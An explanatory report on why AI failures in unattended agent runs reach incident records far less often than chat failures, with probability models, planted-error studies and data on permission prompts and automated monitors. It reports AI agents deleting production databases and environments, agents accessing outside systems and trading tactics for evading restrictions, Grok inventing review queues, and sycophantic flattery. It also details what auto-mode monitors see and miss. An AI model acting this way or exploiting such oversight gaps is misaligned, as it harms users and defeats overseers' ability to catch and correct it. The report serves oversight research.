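# Unequal detection of AI failures in chat and in unattended agent runs

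## How an AI failure becomes a recorded incident

In chat, a person sends a message to an AI model, reads the reply and decides what to do next. The same models also work as agents. A person or company gives the agent a task and access to tools, and the agent carries out the task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or making web requests. One such session is called an agent run. A run, or part of one, is unattended when no person watches the actions as they happen.

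An AI failure, or misbehaviour, is a case in which the system acts, by error or by intent, against what its user or operator asked for or would accept. The public learns about failures mostly from user complaints, developer notices, and entries in incident databases, which are public or private collections of reported AI failures. A failure that nobody notices is not reported, and a person reading a chat has a different chance of noticing one than a person who left an agent working alone. Chats and unattended agent runs can therefore leave very different records even if the systems fail equally often.

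### One task done two ways

A shop owner whose customer database has filled up with duplicate entries might ask a chatbot how to remove them. The chatbot explains a rule for spotting duplicates and gives a command that applies it. If the rule wrongly treats any two customers with the same name as one person, it is on the owner's screen, in a reply a few lines long, before any data has changed. The owner may well miss the error, but has had a fair chance to catch it.

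The owner can also give an agent access to the database in the evening and tell it to clean up overnight. The agent lists the tables, looks at some rows, writes a script, hits an error, rewrites the script, runs it, counts the remaining rows and finishes with a short summary. The same faulty rule is now one line in a script, among two hundred actions. In the morning the owner reads that the agent removed 1,900 duplicates. Some of the deleted records were for real customers. The transcript, the stored log of the run's actions and their results, contains everything needed to find the mistake, but a summary that reports success gives the owner little reason to open it. How much of a run people inspect while it is in progress varies with the tool and the person.

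Some agent failures are impossible to overlook. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, on April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the whole production database and the backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Some of those firms then could not find records for people arriving to pick up their cars. The founder, Jer Crane, described the episode publicly on X. If an agent had instead merged a few hundred customer records at the same company, it would have broken the owner's trust just as surely, but the error might have been discovered months later or never.

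### The steps between a failure and its record

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories*, describe entry into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. The harm has to be detectable (detection), and someone has to recognise it as an AI failure (attribution). A record of it has to be created and survive (recording), and reach someone who reports it (disclosure). The database also has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

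To detect a failure, someone or something must inspect the output and then recognize that it is wrong. In the chat version of the clean-up, inspection takes almost no extra effort because the owner has to read the reply to use it, but the owner may not know enough to spot a bad rule. In the overnight version, it is uncertain whether anyone inspects the script. The inspector can also be a monitor, an automated system (usually another AI model) that reads transcripts or actions and flags suspect ones. Both people and monitors catch failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. That percentage covers only detected incidents, so it doesn't show how many were missed by both.

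Even when the damage is obvious, a failure may not be attributed to AI. In December 2025, a cost-tracking service at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, went down. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the outage lasted 13 hours, that it began after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and "not AI", since any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

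The two accounts can both be true. An engineer may have had broader permissions than intended, and an agent using those permissions may have taken a destructive step that nobody wanted. That step alone would make this an AI failure under the definition given above. Under a rule that allows only one root cause, however, the event would be recorded as an access-control problem and not as an AI incident. Amazon also said that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption, so a count of user complaints would have been zero whichever account is right.

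Chat use has attribution problems too, though milder ones. A business owner who copied a bad command from a chat and ran it by hand may blame their own typing when they find customer records missing a month later.

Agent runs often have an advantage at the recording step because the software usually logs each action. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on incidents in their own systems, while public databases hold only what someone has publicly reported or voluntarily submitted. However, Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of current agents may not support tracing an incident back to its cause, particularly where several agents work together, and that keeping user data for this purpose raises privacy concerns.

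Even a well-logged failure goes unrecorded publicly unless someone with access to the log discloses it. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) compare such failures to the "dark figure" of crime, the offences that never reach police statistics. They argue that when an AI developer operates an agent, it also controls the record, the labels on it and the timing of its release. A chat user has a copy of the evidence and can post a screenshot immediately. When an agent works inside a company, the only people with the transcript may be those with the most to lose from publishing it.

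Definitions exclude a further share of failures at the last stage. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built from submissions, accepts alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is implicated. The legal definitions that Sidhu and colleagues compare are much narrower. A "serious incident" under the EU AI Act requires consequences such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so near misses don't count. California's SB 53 requires a death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or deception of the developer that materially raises such a risk. The shop's missing customers could enter the AI Incident Database if anyone submitted a report, but they would fall far short of California's threshold.

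### True rate, detection probability and observed rate

Two quantities describe this path in numbers. The true rate, *r*, is the share of conversations or runs in which a failure occurred, whether or not anyone noticed. The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that a failure which occurred enters the record in question. The word "detection" in *d* covers the whole path into the record, so *d* is smaller than the chance of passing the detection filter alone. It is the product of the chances of passing each step, given that the failure has passed the steps before it:

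*d* = P(detected | failure) × P(attributed | detected) × P(recorded | attributed) × P(disclosed | recorded)

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds even when the steps influence one another, as they surely do. A deleted production database, for example, is easy to detect and makes a good story, so people who detect one are more likely to disclose it than a subtle error. Conditional probabilities account for this dependence, which would be lost if we multiplied the overall share of failures that people detect by the overall share that they disclose.

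The terms in the product depend on where the failure might be recorded. A company's internal incident log doesn't need the disclosure term, while a public database needs additional terms for capture and scope. The same failure therefore has a different *d* for each place where it might be recorded.

If every record corresponds to a real failure, and no failure has more than one record, then the observed rate, the share of conversations or runs with a failure on record, is on average

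observed rate = *r* × *d*

The fractions of failures that pass each step multiply, so moderate losses add up quickly. Four steps that each let through 80% of failures leave 41% at the end, and six such steps leave 26%. Mengesha and colleagues likewise write that the biases in their funnel "compound multiplicatively". *d* can also never exceed its smallest factor, so logging every agent run perfectly adds nothing to the record if nobody reads the logs.

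Invented figures can illustrate how unequal detection affects a comparison. Suppose there are 10,000 chats and 10,000 unattended agent runs, and the true failure rate is 1% in both.

| | Chat use | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| True rate (*r*) | 1% | 1% |
| Failures that occur | 100 | 100 |
| Detection probability (*d*) | 40% | 5% |
| Expected records | 40 | 5 |
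| Observed rate | 0.4% | 0.05% |

Suppose chat uses and agent runs both fail 1% of the time, with 100 failures each, and that 40 of the chat failures and 5 of the agent failures are expected to be recorded. Someone who saw only the records would wrongly conclude that chat fails eight times as often. Agents would have to fail in 8% of runs to produce as many records as chat does at 1%. Real counts would vary around these expected values, and the 5 could easily be a 3 or an 8.

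An eightfold gap in *d* can arise in more than one way. Detection may account for all of it, with 80% of failures detected in chat and 10% in agent runs, while the last three steps together pass on half of detected failures in both. Or agent runs may do half as well as chat at each of three steps, which multiplies to an eighth. The records would look the same in both cases. More inspection would close the gap in the first case, but in the second it would still leave agent failures a quarter as likely as chat failures to reach the record.

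In practice, incident databases often combine several failures into one record or split one failure across several. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures, gives one record to a coordinated advisory, a malware campaign or a victim event, however many downloads or victims it involved. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor builds its entries from news articles, which it groups within a rolling four-day window. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an incident may therefore get several entries if newspapers cover it again weeks later. They still think a database with some double counting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so much goes unreported.

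The comparison of "10,000 uses of each kind" also depends on what counts as one use. A conversation may consist of three replies, and an agent run of several hundred actions. If each action has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of failing, about 1% of 100-action runs contain at least one failure. A system can therefore be very reliable per action and still have the same true failure rate per run as a chatbot has per conversation. A comparison has to use either rates per action or rates per run throughout, because they measure different things.

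### What a raw count mixes together

The number of recorded incidents equals the number of uses times the failure rate *r* times the fraction of failures that are recorded, *d*. A rising count may therefore mean that people are using the systems more, that the systems are failing more often, or that more failures are being detected and reported. Mengesha and colleagues call these factors exposure, hazard and the propensity of incidents to be observed and reported, and note that raw counts conflate them. *The Agent Incident Registry* warns that none of its counts estimates how common agent failures are, because it samples public disclosures and has no count of the runs behind them. An analyst who knows the number of uses and *d* can calculate *r* by dividing the number of recorded incidents per use by *d*, with complications that depend on how well *d* is known.

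We can split *d* further into the chance that somebody notices a failure and the chance that somebody then publishes it. Two cases from 2026 show how large the gaps between a failure, its discovery and its publication can be.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet. It had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the company began this search only after agents running on OpenAI's models had compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff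 found in August while preparing material for METR, an independent research organisation. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which was added to the public count in September. For those eight months, the failure was part of the true failure rate but absent from every public record, and it was found because of a break-in at another company and an outside investigation. A detection probability therefore needs a date, because a failure that is missing from a record may be added later.

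Most of the delay in the fourth incident came before Anthropic noticed it; the company published within weeks of finding it. When OpenAI's agents misused a German-language wiki, the delay was in publication. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, drawing on Reuters, dates the start of the activity to May. The agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a site for programmers, and used its pages to trade tactics for completing tasks and evading restrictions. A moderator was removing pages by June. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the activity in late August. OpenAI officials had learnt of it weeks before the Reuters report and had not disclosed it. The company acknowledged the episode on September 5, after Reuters had published, and said, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse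 of German wiki* (2026), that the industry had no clear standard yet for reporting misalignment, its term for unintended behaviour by AI systems. A count of published incidents made in July would therefore have missed the wiki incident, although it had already happened. Whether a count of noticed incidents would have included it depends on whose notice counts, because the moderator had seen the unwanted pages in June but they were not publicly attributed to OpenAI's agents until September.

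## What people reading a chat notice and what they miss

The worked example above assumed that chat failures are much more likely to be recorded than failures in unattended runs. Chat does make failures easier to notice. As in the shop owner's case, replies are usually short and do nothing until the person acts on them. They also arrive one at a time and go to the person who asked, who knows what the request meant.

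For these reasons, somebody will probably see a failure in a chat. Whether that person recognises it depends largely on the kind of failure.

### Three kinds of chat failure

People reading a chat need no expertise to spot some failures, such as a refusal, an insult or a contradiction. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams and gives an example in which the exam question was about owning dogs or cats, but the feedback mentioned birds and fish.

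Readers need outside knowledge to recognise other failures, such as wrong medical advice or a citation to an article that does not exist. In the same exam study, some feedback did not mention that the Spearman coefficient, a measure of correlation, also works for ranked data. The explanation would have looked fine to a student still learning the subject.

Readers may welcome some failures, such as flattery or agreement with a false belief, so they have little reason to look for a problem. Some of these failures also take expertise to spot. For example, when a chatbot endorses someone's mistaken idea about a medicine, it takes medical knowledge to notice the error.

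Asking people how often they meet errors reveals only the errors they recognised. In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Another 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. Some of the 18% may have believed the hallucinations they read. To measure what readers miss, researchers need seeded failures, which are failures they plant on purpose.

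### Experiments with planted errors

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday decisions each to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. The assistant gave a reply of about 200 words for each decision, and two of the three replies broke a requirement shown on the same screen. In one case, the lock had to be in place within a week, but the assistant recommended one that took two weeks to deliver. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences.

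| Replies with a planted error | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Participant named the error when asking for changes | 38% | 30% |
| Participant later reported having noticed it | 50% | 40% |
| Participant later reported noticing it or suspecting a problem | 73% | 63% |
| Participant accepted the whole reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Only the difference in acceptance between the two columns was statistically significant. People who had answered the assistant's questions also spent less time reviewing the replies, an average of 55 seconds versus 81, and felt that the assistant understood them better.

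The share of participants who named the error is probably the best measure of detection. Participants reported what they had noticed only after the researchers had explained each error, so hindsight may have raised the self-reported figures. Even when people said they had noticed the problem, they left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of cases.

The experiment made detection fairly easy because the replies were short and the instructions told participants to check each one against the requirements. But participants didn't have to use the lock afterwards, so a real buyer might check more carefully.

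Errors that require checking another source seem to be much harder to catch. In a pilot with 21 people, each person saw one reply that broke a requirement and one that contradicted a supporting source. Six people found the broken requirement and one found the factual error. The researchers dropped factual errors from the main study because so few people caught them. The pilot was too small to give a precise rate, but it suggests that the main study's rates of 30% to 38% would overstate how often people catch false facts.

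### When the reader likes the failure

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues asked 24 machine-learning novices to fix faulty models with the help of two chatbots, one that endorsed the user's misconceptions and one that corrected them. Participants did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, yet 71% said they noticed no difference, and on average participants rated the two equally helpful and reliable.

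People can recognise flattery when it is strong enough and a researcher asks them about it. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people rate replies about personal and work conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, rose with the level of flattery, and in most conditions the most flattering replies did not seem the warmest. The novices had a harder job because they were busy with a task of their own and would have had to know that their own idea was wrong to see that the chatbot was agreeing too readily.

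Recognising flattery may not be enough to resist it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a flattering chatbot without reducing its effect on them.

Users can even rate a flattering reply higher than a better one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering replies 9% higher in quality than other replies, and said they were 13% more likely to use the flattering model again for similar questions.

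*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model that differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version instructed to put accuracy first ended up correct on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version, which had no special instructions, and 8.7% for the most flattering version. The researchers then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of the versions. They gave the accurate version the lowest scores for respect and satisfaction, and their ratings of the ordinary and most flattering versions did not differ significantly.

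A company that looked only at the ratings would not have known that one version gave way under pressure far more than another. This doesn't prove that users prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy test and the discussions were separate tasks, and the accurate version may have lost points for its tone.

### How often readers rate or complain

A reader who recognises a failure still has to report it. Most chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for this, but people seldom press them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 replies, or 0.6%. An AI classifier found a negative tone in about 7% of their messages, or roughly 2,500. Even if every rating was a thumbs-down on a reply that drew a negative message, more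 than nine in ten such replies went unrated.

Feedback rates vary between products. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that users of an earlier chatbot gave a thumbs-down to 2.2% of its messages and a thumbs-up to 2.6%. In a survey of 526 people about ChatGPT's feedback buttons for *Constraining Participation* (2024), 34.6% of those who had never rated a reply didn't know they could.

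Users give far more feedback in their next messages than through the feedback buttons. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in the user's own words in 485 of 1,000 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. All 1,000 had more than one user message. Developers can use that feedback only if a person or program searches the conversations for it.

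Users don't comment on many failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used AI models to label 100,000 English WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models found failures in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and 9% were mixed.

Readers may have noticed some of the 79% of failures that they gave no overt sign of noticing. In 63% of all the conversations, the user sent only one message and so wrote nothing after seeing the reply. Some of these users may have spotted the mistake and left in annoyance. Among conversations with more than one user message, 50% of failures drew no overt sign. A company that waits for complaints, though, can't tell a user who leaves silently from one who believes a false answer.

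When Potts and Sudhof ran 2,000 of the old prompts on four newer models, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again classified as invisible, but no user had read the new replies, so this result provides little evidence about what people notice.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the problem got past the company's checks. OpenAI had begun to use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal, a score that training pushes a model to increase. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

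Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and the results suggested that they liked it. The results of its standard tests of the model's behaviour were generally good too, although none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, largely because users seemed to like it. OpenAI had used user approval both to help shape the model and to help judge whether it was good enough, and neither use can reveal flattery if people like being flattered.

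The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions late that night and on Monday started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI writes that it had been monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, but does not say specifically what alerted it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions AI experts, former executives and users who worried about a chatbot that praised almost any idea, including harmful ones.

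Three days from the start of the rollout to recognition is quick, and the number of users probably helped. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If only one in 100,000 of them had complained, OpenAI would have had 5,000 complaints about the same behaviour. A company can therefore be likely to discover the pattern even when any single flattering reply is very unlikely to lead to a complaint. The detection probability *d* describes single failures, so it can be very low even for a problem that becomes widely known.

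### Grok's invented review queue

When a failure affects only one user, there are few people who could notice it. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a collection of incidents that users posted on X, includes a report about xAI's chatbot, Grok, and its handling of edits to Grokipedia. Users can suggest changes to this online encyclopedia, but only Grok can make them (CJR, *Grok Is Now Editing Itself*, 2026). Over several months, Grok repeatedly referred to internal review queues, ticket numbers, waiting times of 48 to 72 hours and ways to escalate a case to human staff. According to the report, these systems either did not exist or Grok could not access them, and Grok admitted this when the user confronted it.

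The user could see the false statements the whole time but could not check them, because a fake ticket number looks like a real one and the user could not see xAI's internal records. Waiting would not have settled the matter quickly either. Grokipedia does have a real "in review" queue, and Lawfare (2026) found suggestions that had been in it for more than six weeks, so a long delay would have been weak evidence that the queue Grok described was invented.

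The case rests on a single user's report. Shaffer Shane and colleagues screened the posts for plausibility but acknowledge some may be inauthentic. Grok's admission adds little support, since chatbots often concede when challenged, as they did in Naveed and Fain's accuracy test.

### Output that nobody reads

All of these figures are for replies that a person read. Many replies from chat models go unread because a program sent the request. A shop might use software that passes each customer email to a chat model, asks whether it is a complaint, and files it according to the answer. The model receives a message and writes a reply, as it does in a chat, but if it mislabels a complaint as spam, nobody sees the mistake. The shop may find out when the customer writes again, or not at all. Potts and Sudhof expect that most interactions with AI systems will soon be with other AIs, with no person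 directly involved.

A person who carefully reads and approves each command before an agent runs it is in much the same position as someone reading a chat. Detection therefore depends more on whether anyone reads the output before it takes effect than on whether the product is a chatbot or an agent.

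## How much of an agent's work people inspect while it runs

Users seldom read every command an agent issues before it runs, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, no longer requires them to by default. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents like this one, which write and run software on the user's computer and let the user decide how many actions need approval.

### Prompts, allow-rules and automated checks

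In its manual mode, Claude Code shows a permission prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the prompt shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command itself, `npm test`. The user can approve the command, refuse it, approve it and stop being asked about similar commands, or let an automated check handle further approvals. Actions that only read, such as searching a folder, usually run without a prompt, so even a user who reads every prompt does not see every action in advance.

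An approval prompt shows the command but not necessarily what it will do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. A few reports involved both problems.

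A user who chooses not to be asked again creates an allow-rule, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. For shell commands, the rule also applies to later sessions on the same project. It can be as narrow as the project's tests or as broad as any Python program. Users can also turn on bypass mode, which lets nearly every action run without a prompt. They can still watch the output as it appears and interrupt the agent, but it does not wait for their approval.

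In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model reviews commands before they run and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve something harmful. File reads and edits inside the project mostly skip the check. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue, and the user gets a notification. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. The user therefore gets no notice of dangerous actions that the check lets through.

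OpenAI has built a similar check for its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate its effect in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. The agent took 9,280 of them in a sandbox, a restricted environment where actions need no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, but the automated check approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The check thus reduced the actions put to a person from 720 to three, although the ratio depends on the task and the settings.

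### How users supervised Claude Code in early 2026

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approval in about 20% of their sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Most stretches of work were short enough to watch. The median turn, measured from when the agent starts working until it stops for any reason, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns grew, though, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling somewhat. A 45-minute turn lasts as long as 60 median turns, so long turns make up a disproportionate share of an agent's work.

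Anthropic also examined actions by agents built by its customers. On the simplest tasks, 87% of actions showed some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Both figures are upper bounds, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. Approving each step also becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so the most complex work probably gets the least inspection per action.

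### The August 2026 figures

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed before it started to edit. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover any Python or JavaScript program.

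Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them, and a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading. OpenAI's automated check approved 99.1% of the requests it received in real use, yet it refused 90.3% of the dangerous actions in a test of cases where an agent oversteps its instructions. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive either, because a user may reject a sound plan after deciding they want something else.

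In a survey of 203 people who use coding agents, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Careful review of the finished code is therefore weak evidence that someone also reads the commands they approve. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

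Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most plans on August 14, and later for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. People who had set a different default could keep it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

### The trial with a planted command

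To find out how well people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

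The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused. The other figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
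| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both missed the same 110 commands, about one in ten. Using both together would have caught 943, only six more than auto mode alone. Because the number of planted commands is known, researchers can also use these counts to test methods for estimating how many failures go unseen.

Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop fits what *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) and others call approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

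The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted, and some may have assumed that the test environment was disposable. People protecting their own files might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas many real failures are harder to recognise. The 13.6% could therefore be too low or too high for ordinary use.

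Anthropic also commissioned the trial and sells the product that came out ahead. Its engineers had reported that an earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. They wrote that for someone who reviews every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe, but noted that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

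People did better in a smaller university experiment in which they reviewed finished code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a planted defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill in Python improved detection, but experience with agents did not.

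That 39% is close to the 30% to 38% of planted errors that chat users named in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the similarity suggests that people who examine an agent's work may recognise errors about as often as people reading a chat. If so, much of the gap in detection between chat and unattended agent runs would come from people examining so little of the agent's work.

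Attention can also fade quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had included a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small, and visible failures did not raise the detection rate overall.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with ones that used auto mode. All came from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged them for review. An AI model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious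 harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested.

Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions were flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 contained serious harm and were flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common. This could happen if, for example, sessions are also flagged for dangerous attempts that auto mode blocks. If more harmless sessions were flagged in manual mode instead, the figures could understate the difference.

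Users also choose a mode based on the work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and verifies each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm. The comparison therefore gives some reason to doubt that manual approval is safer in practice, but it can't be used to estimate how often either mode leads to harm.

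### A model of partial inspection

A simple formula shows how the amount of inspection affects detection. Suppose a person reads a share *s* of an agent's actions and recognises a bad action with probability *c* when they read it. They catch any given bad action with probability *sc* and miss it with probability 1 − *sc*. If a run contains *k* bad actions, and the person's chances of catching them are independent, the person misses all of them with probability (1 − *sc*)^*k*. So

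P(at least one bad action caught) = 1 − (1 − *sc*)^*k*

If the person reads a tenth of the actions (*s* = 0.1) and recognises half of the bad ones they read (*c* = 0.5), they have a 5% chance of catching a single bad action. With five bad actions, the chance of catching at least one is about 23%, and it takes 14 to pass 50%. A failure with only one wrong step is therefore much easier to miss than one that keeps recurring.

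In the trial, *c* was 0.136 for dangerous commands in prompts. A value for *s*, the share of bad actions that people see, is harder to find. In OpenAI's snapshot, manual approval would have put 7.2% of all actions in front of a person, but people would probably see a larger share of the bad ones, because prompts are meant to single out riskier actions. For a command that deletes a database, *s* may be close to 1 if the agent always has to ask first. For the faulty rule in the shop owner's clean-up script, it could be close to 0, because an agent can often edit files in its own project without asking.

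More prompts do not necessarily mean more detection, because the share of flagged bad actions that the user catches (*c*) can fall as the share that the agent asks about (*s*) rises. Suppose one agent asks about 30% of its bad actions, and its prompts are rare enough that the user catches 17% of those. Another agent asks about all of its bad actions, but prompts so often that the user catches only 5%. The user catches about 5% of all bad actions with either agent. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument in general terms, treating human attention as a limited budget and concluding that asking about everything can be less safe than asking selectively.

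The formula overstates the chance of detection when the chances of catching different bad actions are linked. Someone who watches one run in ten from start to finish and ignores the other nine still reads a tenth of all actions. But with five bad actions in a run, their chance of catching at least one is only about 10%, not 23%, because nine runs in ten get no inspection. Repeated mistakes have a similar effect, because a person who accepts a faulty rule the first time they see it will probably accept it the next four times.

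### Whether experienced users watch instead

People can supervise an agent without approving each action. In the February study, users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. Someone who follows the output may read many actions that would never have triggered an approval prompt, and may read them more attentively than someone clicking through dozens of requests.

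Interruptions are only weak evidence of how much of an agent's work people inspect. In 32% of cases, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which may well mean they had noticed a mistake. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in other cases the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. A higher rate of interruptions also does not measure the share of failures people catch.

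Wu and colleagues' survey supports the idea only in part. Of their respondents, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But those who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that some developers may have shifted their attention from approving actions to watching them. Researchers could test this by planting failures in runs that experienced users are watching, as Anthropic's trial did with prompts.

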